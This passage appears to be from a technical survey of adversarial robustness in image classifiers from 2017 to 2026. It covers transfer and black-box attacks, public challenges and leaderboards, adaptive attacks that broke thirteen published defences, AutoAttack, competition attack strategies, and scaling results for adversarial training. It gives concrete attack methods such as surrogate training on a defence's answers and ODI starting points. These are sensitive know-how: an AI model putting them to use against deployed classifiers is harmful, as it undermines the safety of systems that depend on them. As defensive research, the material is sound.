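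"PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models" argues for its method on the grounds that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 to 18 points. It questions whether many companies would accept this loss to stop an attacker who is unlikely to have the weights. However, PubDef depends on the weights staying secret. The paper acknowledges that people can extract a model from software or devices that contain it, and that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. PubDef would lose all its robustness if the weights leaked, while an adversarially trained network would keep some.

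### When the black-box attack does more damage

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) examines how nine recent defences perform against black-box attacks, most of which their developers had tested mainly with white-box attacks. One of the nine, BUZz, was by Mahmood, van Dijk and other colleagues, who had already tested it against a similar black-box attacker. Mahmood and colleagues warn that white-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness. The warning makes sense only for measured robustness, since an attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. Measured accuracy under either kind of attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A gradient attack normally gives the lower figure when the gradients are useful, but if the defence masks its gradients, the attack may stall where a black-box attack, which never uses them,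 still succeeds.

One of the nine defences, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), works by masking gradients. In each layer it keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations are the largest, making the output jump. The gradient gives the slope between two jumps, so it is of little use for predicting the output beyond the next one. A surrogate model with ordinary activations has no such jumps, so an attacker can use its gradients to craft adversarial images and then apply them to the k-WTA model.

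The study's strongest attack adapts the surrogate to the defence:

1. The attacker sends training images to the defence and records its answers, discarding the true labels.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on these answers, so that it imitates the defence and not just the task.
3. The attacker makes a shifted copy of every image, using the surrogate's gradients, and asks the defence to label the copies as well.
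4. After four rounds of training, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate and sends the results to the defence.

If the attacker uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the surrogate's final training set contains 400,000 images. The attacker therefore needs far more queries in total than the 1,000 per image allowed in the 2018 challenge, but can reuse the surrogate to attack any number of images.

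The table gives results for an untargeted momentum attack on CIFAR-10. In the weaker version, the attacker trains the surrogate on the true labels and sends no queries.

| Defence | Unmodified images | Surrogate trained on true labels | Surrogate trained on the defence's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| ADP | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 38.5% | 13.5% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% |
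| BUZz, eight networks | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% |

ADP, which trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, and k-WTA gave no protection against the simpler attack and did worse than an undefended network against the adapted one. This k-WTA network's true robust accuracy under the same budget cannot exceed 13.5%, even if a gradient attack measures a higher figure. Mahmood and colleagues attribute k-WTA's worse result to its slightly lower ordinary accuracy, which they trace to software differences. They have no explanation for the result of ADP, whose ordinary accuracy was higher than the undefended network's.

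Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points on CIFAR-10, and seven did on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 could both reject an image as suspicious. The Odds Are Odd applies a statistical test to noisy copies of the image, and BUZz rejects the image unless several networks, each with its own secret transformation, agree on the label. A rejected image counts as a success for the defence, which helps explain how BUZz could score higher under attack than on unmodified images. Rejection also deprives the attacker of training labels for the surrogate. In exchange, both defences lost 17 to 21 points of accuracy on unmodified images.

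The Odds Are Odd follows the usual pattern of being more robust to black-box attacks than to white-box ones. Other researchers had already used white-box attacks to expose flaws in its test, yet it more than doubled accuracy under the adapted black-box attack. BUZz relies on secret transformations that a white-box attacker would know, so its 92.6% doesn't indicate its white-box accuracy.

Black-box results also depend heavily on the attacker's resources. When the attacker had only 1% of the training images, the undefended network kept 79.3% accuracy under the adapted attack, three times its accuracy when the attacker had all of them. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training to measure each defence by itself, so their results concern image transformations, detectors and unusual architectures, and are not evidence against the methods that won the challenge.

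### Adversarially trained networks under newer black-box attacks

Later researchers dealt with masking by including a black-box attack in the standard white-box test. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combines three gradient-based attacks with the black-box Square attack and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. A good AutoAttack score therefore partly reflects robustness to a black-box attack. Croce and Hein found that one or more of the attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

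Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on leading ImageNet defences at a budget of 4/255. Most developers of such attacks had tested them on undefended networks or with larger budgets. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, changed the label of 87.4% of images on a standard network but only 2.2% on one that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained in 2020. Networks that resisted AutoAttack generally resisted the black-box attacks too, and Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

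That conclusion fits the defences they tested, which were designed to withstand white-box attacks. It would not be useful for ranking PubDef, which beats adversarial training under transfer attacks but has no white-box robustness. The proxy also became less informative near the top of the ranking, where newer defences added less and less robustness to black-box attacks.

Using robust networks as surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.5 percentage points across attacks and targets. BASES, which uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate, improved from 1.3% to 12.6% against the most robust networks. Djilani and colleagues point out that publishing a robust model therefore gives attackers a better surrogate, and that this effect had not been considered in any of the 20 leading ImageNet defences they reviewed.

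The 2.2% for LGV probably reflects its surrogates as much as the strength of the defence. In the PubDef tests, the most damaging transfer attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, also from Salman and colleagues, from 63.0% to 36.2%, a loss of more than two-fifths of the images it had classified correctly. The two studies used different attacks and perhaps different versions of the network, but half of the 24 surrogates in the PubDef tests had some form of robust training.

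## 2017 to 2021: contests and leaderboards that gave attackers the defended model

In 2017, Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited outsiders to attack two of its adversarially trained networks, first with the weights hidden and then with them published. Because the networks stayed the same, the results show how much an attacker gains from having the weights.

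### The same network with and without its weights

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code and architecture for their *MNIST challenge* but kept the weights and random seed secret. They also published a hash of the model file so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. The group ran the network on these images and sent back its predictions. Their second challenge, *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), worked the same way with a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

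The group released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December. It closed each black-box leaderboard and opened a white-box one for the same network. The MNIST leaderboard accepted entries until May 2022.

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack while the weights were secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| FGSM with the weights | 96.36% | 54.92% |
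| One run of PGD with the weights | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Best attack with the weights | 88.00% | 44.00% |

Access to the weights let attackers lower accuracy by about 5 more percentage points on MNIST and 19 more on CIFAR-10, but only if they searched thoroughly. On MNIST, a single gradient step through the network itself lowered accuracy less than the best transfer attack did, and one run of 100-step PGD lowered it only slightly more.

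The best surrogate also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the strongest transfer attack used the group's public adversarially trained network and cut the target's accuracy to 63.39%, while an attack using an ordinary network cut it only to 85.23%. On MNIST, PGD on the public adversarially trained network was the weakest attack on the leaderboard, leaving accuracy at 97.79%, and a single-step attack on an ordinary network lowered it to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr lowered it to 93.54% by attacking three adversarially trained copies at once. The best black-box entry, AdvGAN, trained a neural network to produce the perturbations. The CIFAR-10 black-box leaderboard lists only the organisers' own attacks, so either few outsiders tried or none did better.

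Accuracy fell slowly once the weights were public. On MNIST, it went from 89.62% in November 2017 to 88.00% in August 2021, a difference of 162 images. One of the stronger entries, the Square attack, used only the network's scores but reduced accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD did with 50 restarts. Athalye and colleagues listed a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking, so even this well-tested network probably masked its gradients slightly.

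The 44.00% for CIFAR-10 comes from Tashiro, Song and Ermon, in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, who changed how PGD chooses its starting points. PGD normally starts from random pixel changes, but these hardly alter the network's logits, so many restarts begin from almost the same output. Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class, giving a list w, and takes a few steps that push the logits in that direction:

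xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ (w · f(xₖ))) )

PGD continues from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the outputs at different starting points rose from 0.38 to 6.41. Tashiro and colleagues took two such steps before each run and needed 3,000 gradient computations per image to reach 44.00%. The best earlier attack, MultiTargeted, which aims at a different wrong class in each restart, had used 180,000 to reach 44.03%.

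### A contest without a perturbation budget

In September 2018, researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a white-box contest with no limit on how far an attacker could change an image. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, argue that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect against someone who rotates the picture or simply takes a new one. They estimate that the images within 16/255 of any ImageNet test image make up at most one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ of all possible images. (Their formula actually gives a far smaller share, about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴.)

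Without a perturbation budget, an attacker could submit a picture of something else, so the organisers needed another way to decide the correct label. They chose a task that people find easy, telling birds from bicycles, and planned to show every submitted image to at least three human judges. An image would count only if all the judges agreed that it clearly showed one and not the other.

A defence could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on any attacker's image, but on a private set of ordinary photographs it could abstain at most 20% of the time and had to label all the rest correctly. A single confident mistake on a valid image would defeat the defence. This is a much stricter standard than robust accuracy, under which a defence that fails on half of the images can still rank first.

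The rules for the prize were as follows:

1. Defenders publish their source code, training code and weights.
2. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the most promising defences by putting a small prize on breaking each one. A team can also pay to stake its own.
3. Attackers submit images at any time, and the organisers publish them each week.
4. The first defence to survive for 90 days after staking wins half of the total prize pool. Attackers share the other half.

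The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: SPSA, the Boundary Attack and a search through rotations and shifts. They expected some entries to beat these attacks without being robust, a flaw that only a contest with live attackers could expose. They wrote one such defence themselves in a few lines of code, which added random noise to the image and rounded the output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the decision boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and the rounding removed the small differences in score that SPSA relies on.

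An ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet abstained on the 20% of images where its confidence was lowest. On the rest, its accuracy was 1.6% under SPSA and 4.0% under the Boundary Attack. In January 2019, an entry based on TRADES, the method that had won the Adversarial Vision Challenge, scored 100% under SPSA and 95% under the Boundary Attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% under all three attacks.

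The full contest appears never to have started. In April 2020, the organisers wrote on their project page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the launch. The page lists no staked defence or winner. The contest's code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a catalogue record updated in December 2025. The perfect warm-up score is therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness, because nobody attacked the network under the contest's rules.

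### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Contests covered only a few defences, and most researchers still tested their own, though with better methods than before. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences came with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defences that claimed white-box robustness from papers at three leading machine learning conferences. They picked defences based on different ideas and reported on every one they picked.

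Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, in most cases to that of an undefended model. When contacted, all but one of the teams that developed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. None of the attacks needed a new technique, so they attributed the problem to how researchers had used existing tools. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

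The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary gradient descent through as much of the defence as possible, and added complications only when that failed. Seven of the thirteen defences had been tested with attacks that did not target the whole defence, the same mistake that made TSAIL's denoiser look stronger than it was in 2017.

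A less obvious mistake was to maximise the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence has a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images, and the attacker maximises the sum of two scores, one for fooling each part. An image that scores 10 on the classifier and −2 on the detector totals 8 but is rejected, while an image that scores 1 on both totals only 2 but fools the whole defence. Even a perfect search for the highest total would choose the image that fails. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent. Against several detectors, they instead altered the original image until its features inside the network matched those of a real photograph from another class.

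Attacks that followed gradients worked poorly against some defences, such as the k-Winners-Take-All network. This network masks its gradients, so an attacker does better to estimate slopes from its outputs. Its developers had also combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that such combinations were often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network learns little when the attack used in training cannot find adversarial examples.

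No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Nevertheless, a fixed standard test appeared the same year and soon became the norm.

### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

AutoAttack, a test Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with the same settings on every defence. It runs each attack only on the images that the previous attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

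| Attack | How it works | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls | Defences that look robust because of a badly chosen step size |
| APGD with DLR loss | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed at several wrong classes in turn | Overconfident networks, whose ordinary gradients vanish |
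| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Images on which raising a loss leads nowhere |
| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps those that help, using only the scores | Masked gradients |

The DLR loss, short for "difference of logits ratio", deals with the kind of masking that comes from very large logits. If z holds the logits, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third largest, the untargeted version is

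DLR = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

With logits of (4, 1, 0) and the first class correct, this loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.75, and an attacker can still see which changes help, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would round to zero.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. An earlier list, RobustML, showed the claims of published white-box defences alongside outside analyses, but each analysis used its own attack. RobustBench applies the same test to every model and accepts only models suited to that test. A model's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, and it must always give the same output for the same image. It also must not run an optimisation procedure each time it classifies an image.

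These restrictions exclude many of the designs that need a custom attack, which reconciles a standard test with the findings of Tramèr and colleagues. They rule out random resizing and padding, the runner-up of 2017, but allow TSAIL's denoiser, although the PGD results against it suggest that it would score close to zero. RobustBench also accepts outside evaluations, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a model's robustness. The leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, and the two are often identical or nearly so. For example, one network from 2021 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.58% and a lowest known accuracy of 66.56%, and another has 66.11% and 66.10%.

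### How published scores changed

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly 50 defences and listed the results beside the figures their developers had reported. The table shows six of the 35 CIFAR-10 defences, at a budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The PGD attack used four runs of 25 steps each.

| Defence | Unmodified images | Reported | PGD | AutoAttack |
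|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, largest network | 91.10% | 65.87% | 66.75% | 65.88% |
| MART | 87.50% | 65.04% | 58.09% | 56.29% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 62.14% | 55.33% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 54.02% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.70% | 66.72% | 36.45% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 77.68% | 52.77% | 1.35% |

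TRADES scored 3.4 points below its reported result, which Zhang and colleagues had measured with 1,000 steps of PGD. A 100-step PGD attack in this comparison accounted for most of the drop. This attack used a loss that compares the correct class with the strongest wrong one, and it shrank its step size during each run. For TRADES, these choices mattered more than running ten times as many steps.

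Adversarial interpolation shows how misleading a ranking can be. It was level with the largest network from *Uncovering the Limits* under PGD, at almost 67%, but 29 points behind it under AutoAttack. The two highest reported scores among all 35 defences were 79.67% and 77.68%, which AutoAttack reduced to 40.22% and 1.35%.

The reported score and the AutoAttack score differed by at most 0.05 points for about half of the defences. Their developers had evidently used AutoAttack, or something equally strong, before publishing. By 2021, readers could trust published figures for this kind of defence much more than in 2018.

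### The 2021 competition for white-box attacks

TSAIL, which had won all three tracks in 2017, later helped to organise a contest of its own. Together with Alibaba's security group, it ran a competition for white-box attacks alongside the 2021 CVPR conference on computer vision. The organisers chose the defences, and more than 1,600 teams competed only as attackers. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, describe three stages:

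1. All teams attacked 15 known models, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, on 1,000 images from each dataset.
2. The best 100 teams attacked 15 other models on the same images. The organisers kept these models secret so that nobody could tune an attack to them.
3. The best 20 teams attacked the second set of models again, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 ImageNet images.

The attacks in the second and third stages were still white-box, although their designers could not see the models beforehand. Each attack was a program that ran on the organisers' computers, where it could compute gradients from the model's logits. The attacks were untargeted, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

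The organisers used only adversarially trained models, which they considered the strongest defences available. Such models give deterministic outputs and usable gradients, much as RobustBench requires. The first stage included the original method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and a network with a modified loss function from one of the thirteen papers Tramèr and colleagues had examined. The secret set included a ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues' work on feature denoising, the method behind the winning defence at CAAD.

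An attack could compute at most 100 gradients and 200 predictions per image on average, and had three hours in total on one GPU. Its score was its average misclassification rate over the 15 models, including images that a model would have misclassified without an attack. The winning team, "green hand" from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, scored 51.104% in the final, which left the models with 48.9% accuracy on average. The sixth-placed team scored 50.887%, a difference of about 325 of the 150,000 attacked images. Since six teams with separately designed attacks scored so closely, there was probably little room for improvement within the limit on gradients.

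### How the leading attacks spent their gradients

S3L, the third-placed team, noticed that the adversarially trained models behaved similarly. An attack succeeded easily on about 50% of the images and almost never on about 40%. The outcome of the contest depended on the remaining 10%, for which adversarial examples existed but took many steps to find.

S3L and green hand tried to use fewer gradients on images that were easy or hopeless to attack. S3L began with a five-step attack at a larger budget than permitted, for example double, and then shrank the perturbation to the permitted size. It gave up on any image that withstood the larger attack, which by its own count wrongly dropped only about one image in 10,000. Green hand used up to 17 restarts of 10 to 60 steps each, but kept to an average of 100 gradients by stopping work on an image once the attack had succeeded or the loss stayed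 low. UM-SIAT and BalaBala2020 stopped only after a success and used the saved steps on images where the attack had not yet succeeded.

Starting points made the largest measured difference. BorderLine, the fourth-placed team, published its first-stage score after each change to its attack.

| BorderLine's attack | Misclassification rate, first stage |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18% |
| PGD with ODI starting points | 51.76% |
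| The same, aiming at each wrong class in turn | 52.09% |
| The same with momentum | 52.23% |
| Starting points based on real images instead of ODI | 52.40% |

ODI added 5.6 points, and the later changes together added 0.6. BorderLine's replacement for ODI pushes the attacked image's logits towards those of a random photograph, so each run starts in a direction that real images occupy. Most other leading teams also built on ODI.

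UM-SIAT, which came second, found that the cross-entropy loss often became too small to give a usable gradient, so it divided the logits by the gap between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. This corrects for scale much as the DLR loss does. The team's program also ran a short test on each unknown model to choose the attack automatically. If accuracy dropped sharply when the attack switched from untargeted to targeted steps, the program treated the model as less robust and used the remaining steps on nine target classes. Otherwise it continued with the untargeted loss.

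BalaBala2020, in sixth place, found that successful attacks usually made the model misclassify an image as one of the two most likely wrong classes, and concentrated on those. It also added up the perturbations from different images into one that it could try on every image without computing more gradients.

### A3 and the last tenth of a point

The winning team developed its method into Adaptive Auto Attack (A3), which uses the same settings for every defence. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the ODI directions behind successful attacks were not evenly spread. For most defences, these directions raised the logit of a wrong class and lowered that of the correct class. For a few, including adversarial interpolation, they raised both. For manifold regularisation, they raised the correct class's logit and lowered the wrong one's. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these cases,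 because the attack has to start by moving away from its goal.

A3 learns the pattern for each model as it goes:

1. In the first run, it draws random directions, as ODI does, and records the ones that lead to a successful attack.
2. It adds up the recorded directions and notes, for each class, whether the total is positive or negative.
3. In later runs, it draws new directions that lean the same way for the correct class and for one other class chosen at random. The other classes stay random.
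4. Before each run, it ranks the images by loss and drops those with the lowest. The share it drops grows by ten percentage points per run up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%.
5. The images that remain get more steps, rising from 25 in the first run to 50.

In a separate test, reversing the learned directions weakened the attack on every defence. Manifold regularisation kept 24.8% accuracy with reversed directions, 10.0% with random ones and 7.8% with the learned ones. On most adversarially trained networks, accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point across the three versions of the attack.

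Dropping images can make A3 miss an adversarial example, but it can't make a defence look weaker than it is.

The competition report gives no separate score for each defence, but Liu and colleagues attacked released networks from several of the same papers, with the same architectures. The last column shows how many percentage points lower each network's accuracy was under A3 than on unmodified images.

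| CIFAR-10 defence | Stage | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | A3 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits*, smaller network | 2 and 3 | 89.48% | 62.80% | 62.70% | 26.8 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 1 | 88.25% | 60.04% | 59.98% | 28.3 |
| RST | 1 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.42% | 30.3 |
| Self-adaptive training | 2 and 3 | 83.48% | 53.33% | 53.20% | 30.3 |
| MART | 2 and 3 | 87.50% | 56.29% | 56.20% | 31.3 |
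| TRADES | 1 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.01% | 31.9 |
| HYDRA | 1 | 88.98% | 57.14% | 57.06% | 31.9 |
| Feature scattering | 1 | 89.98% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 53.7 |

The smaller network from *Uncovering the Limits* lost the least accuracy and kept the highest. The five networks that kept more than 56% accuracy under A3 had all trained on additional unlabelled images, while the TRADES and self-adaptive training networks had not. Feature scattering had one of the highest accuracies on unmodified images and by far the lowest under attack.

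A3 reduced the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 defence more than AutoAttack did, but only by about 0.1 percentage points on average. For TRADES the difference was 0.07 points, or seven images out of 10,000. For four ImageNet networks with an L2 budget, the difference was between 0 and 0.08 points. A3's main advantage was speed. On the largest network from *Uncovering the Limits*, it computed about 220 gradients and 449 predictions per image, compared with about 1,290 gradients and 5,120 predictions for AutoAttack.

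Such close agreement doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists. A3 and most of AutoAttack follow gradients, so they could share blind spots, although the Square attack would reveal some of them. The results were less settled for defences with suspected masking. A3 lowered accuracy by another 0.24 points for adversarial interpolation and 0.46 points for manifold regularisation, which lost about a third of the accuracy it had kept under AutoAttack.

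## 2021 to 2026: how image classifiers gained white-box robustness

In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard kept about 66% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. By July 2026 the top network kept 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 adversarially trained RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
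|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A WideResNet-94-16 is a residual network with 94 layers, 16 times as wide as those of the basic design. Swin-L is a large transformer that calculates attention within small windows of the image. All four leaders combine adversarial training with a later addition called MeanSparse. All four date from 2024 or earlier, because Bunzel's comparison includes no newer models.

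### Generated training images

Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD examples from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on attacked test images jumped at epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, and then fell as training continued. The network was learning to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images in ways that did not generalize to new images.

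More training images are the obvious remedy. *Uncovering the Limits* used extra real photographs in 2020. In 2021, several groups began training on images made by generative models. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 record has changed for perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Year | Network | Extra images | Unmodified images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
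| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | not given | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet | Generated | not given | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | Generated | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The first two rows come from the leaderboard data in *Auto-ART* (2026). In the second and third rows, teams led by Sven Gowal and Zekai Wang used the same architecture and trained on generated images. Wang's team had better image generators, which probably explains much of the 4.6-point difference, though other training settings may have changed. Shengyun Peng's team then added 0.4 points by redesigning the network.

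The 73.71% network belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They followed the method of Wang's team closely:

1. Generative models turn random noise into new pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10. The best network trained on 300 million different ones.
2. Training mixes one real photograph with every seven generated ones.
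3. For each picture, ten PGD steps of 2/255 produce a perturbed version. The program then reduces the TRADES loss, with a weight of 5 on the robustness term.
4. After each update, the program also updates a running average of the weights:

   θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

The averaged network depends mostly on the last few hundred updates, and averaging smooths out the jumps between them. The recipe also includes label smoothing and the SiLU activation function, z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU's slope changes gradually, whereas the slope of the more common ReLU, max(0, z), jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The usual argument for SiLU is that smoother gradients help the training attack find stronger examples.

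Bartoldson and colleagues used weight averaging, label smoothing and SiLU in all their networks, so their experiments do not show how much each contributes. They varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the generated images.

### How robustness grows with scale

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. To vary image quality, they used three generators and changed the number of steps one of them took to make each image. They measured quality by FID, a score for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Their datasets' scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, where lower is better.

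They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. For images of perfect quality, the main one is

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. For imperfect images, the formula adjusts B and E according to the FID.

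Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for language models. The factor is much larger here partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and partly because of the ten attack steps.

The formula gives the best balance between N and D for a fixed amount of computation. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times more computation calls for a network about 9 times larger and 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit to the training curves gives a network about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as many images, because adding poor images improves the network little.

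By this standard, Wang's team had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, compared with 267 million in the earlier network. It reached 71.59%, a gain of 0.9 points from balancing network size and data better. Another of their networks reached 71.7% with no real photographs in its own training data. The 73.71% network used more computation and 500 million training samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training set.

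### An estimated limit near 90%

The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. Their record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the largest run. It also applies only to one family of networks trained in one way.

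To find out why there might be a limit, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The people were correct about 64% of the time on average, roughly 25% less often than on the originals. If people and GPT-4 also classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46% and 85.31% respectively.

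Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

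This is good evidence that some perturbations of 8/255 change what a small picture shows. The exact figures are less certain. The team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing those images could only raise its score. The participants also got more than a tenth of the unmodified versions wrong, so the attack did not cause all their errors. And because the attack targeted the network, the results do not show how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool people, as Bartoldson and colleagues note. The close match between 90.46% and the limit predicted by the formula may be partly luck.

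### MeanSparse

The next gain needed no new adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that goes in front of every activation function of a network that has already had adversarial training. For each channel, the designer measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the feature values over the training set. The operation then removes small variations around the mean. In its basic form,

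z′ = μ if |z − μ| ≤ α·σ, and z′ = z otherwise

where α sets the width of the blocked range for the whole network. If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and α·σ is 0.1, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. An attacker who moves the feature from 0.18 to 0.27 achieves nothing at that point in the network.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' network and almost the same accuracy on unmodified images, so it is very probably that network with MeanSparse added. The entry's robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the original network's. The ImageNet leader also builds on a network others had trained, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

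These 1.6 points may be less reliable than the 73.71% they add to, because the function is flat inside the blocked range and the operation could therefore mask gradients. AutoAttack's Square attack would expose severe masking, but it might miss an effect of one or two points.

Independent attacks have tended to confirm AutoAttack's figures for conventional adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compared AutoAttack with another attack, BETA, on leading RobustBench models, and the two performed about equally well.

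Researchers have continued to look for improvements inside the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a 4.99% improvement under combined attacks for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy. A ResNet-18 is far smaller than the record-holding networks, and the gain may shrink on a larger one.

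Robustness tests take a lot of computation, which also makes small differences between papers hard to interpret. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and three of AutoAttack's components. Its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### Architecture and training on ImageNet

On ImageNet, researchers moved from residual networks to newer designs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested a group of RobustBench models on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 4/255. The table shows nine of these models.

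| Network | Year | Weights (millions) | Unmodified images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 68.9 | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
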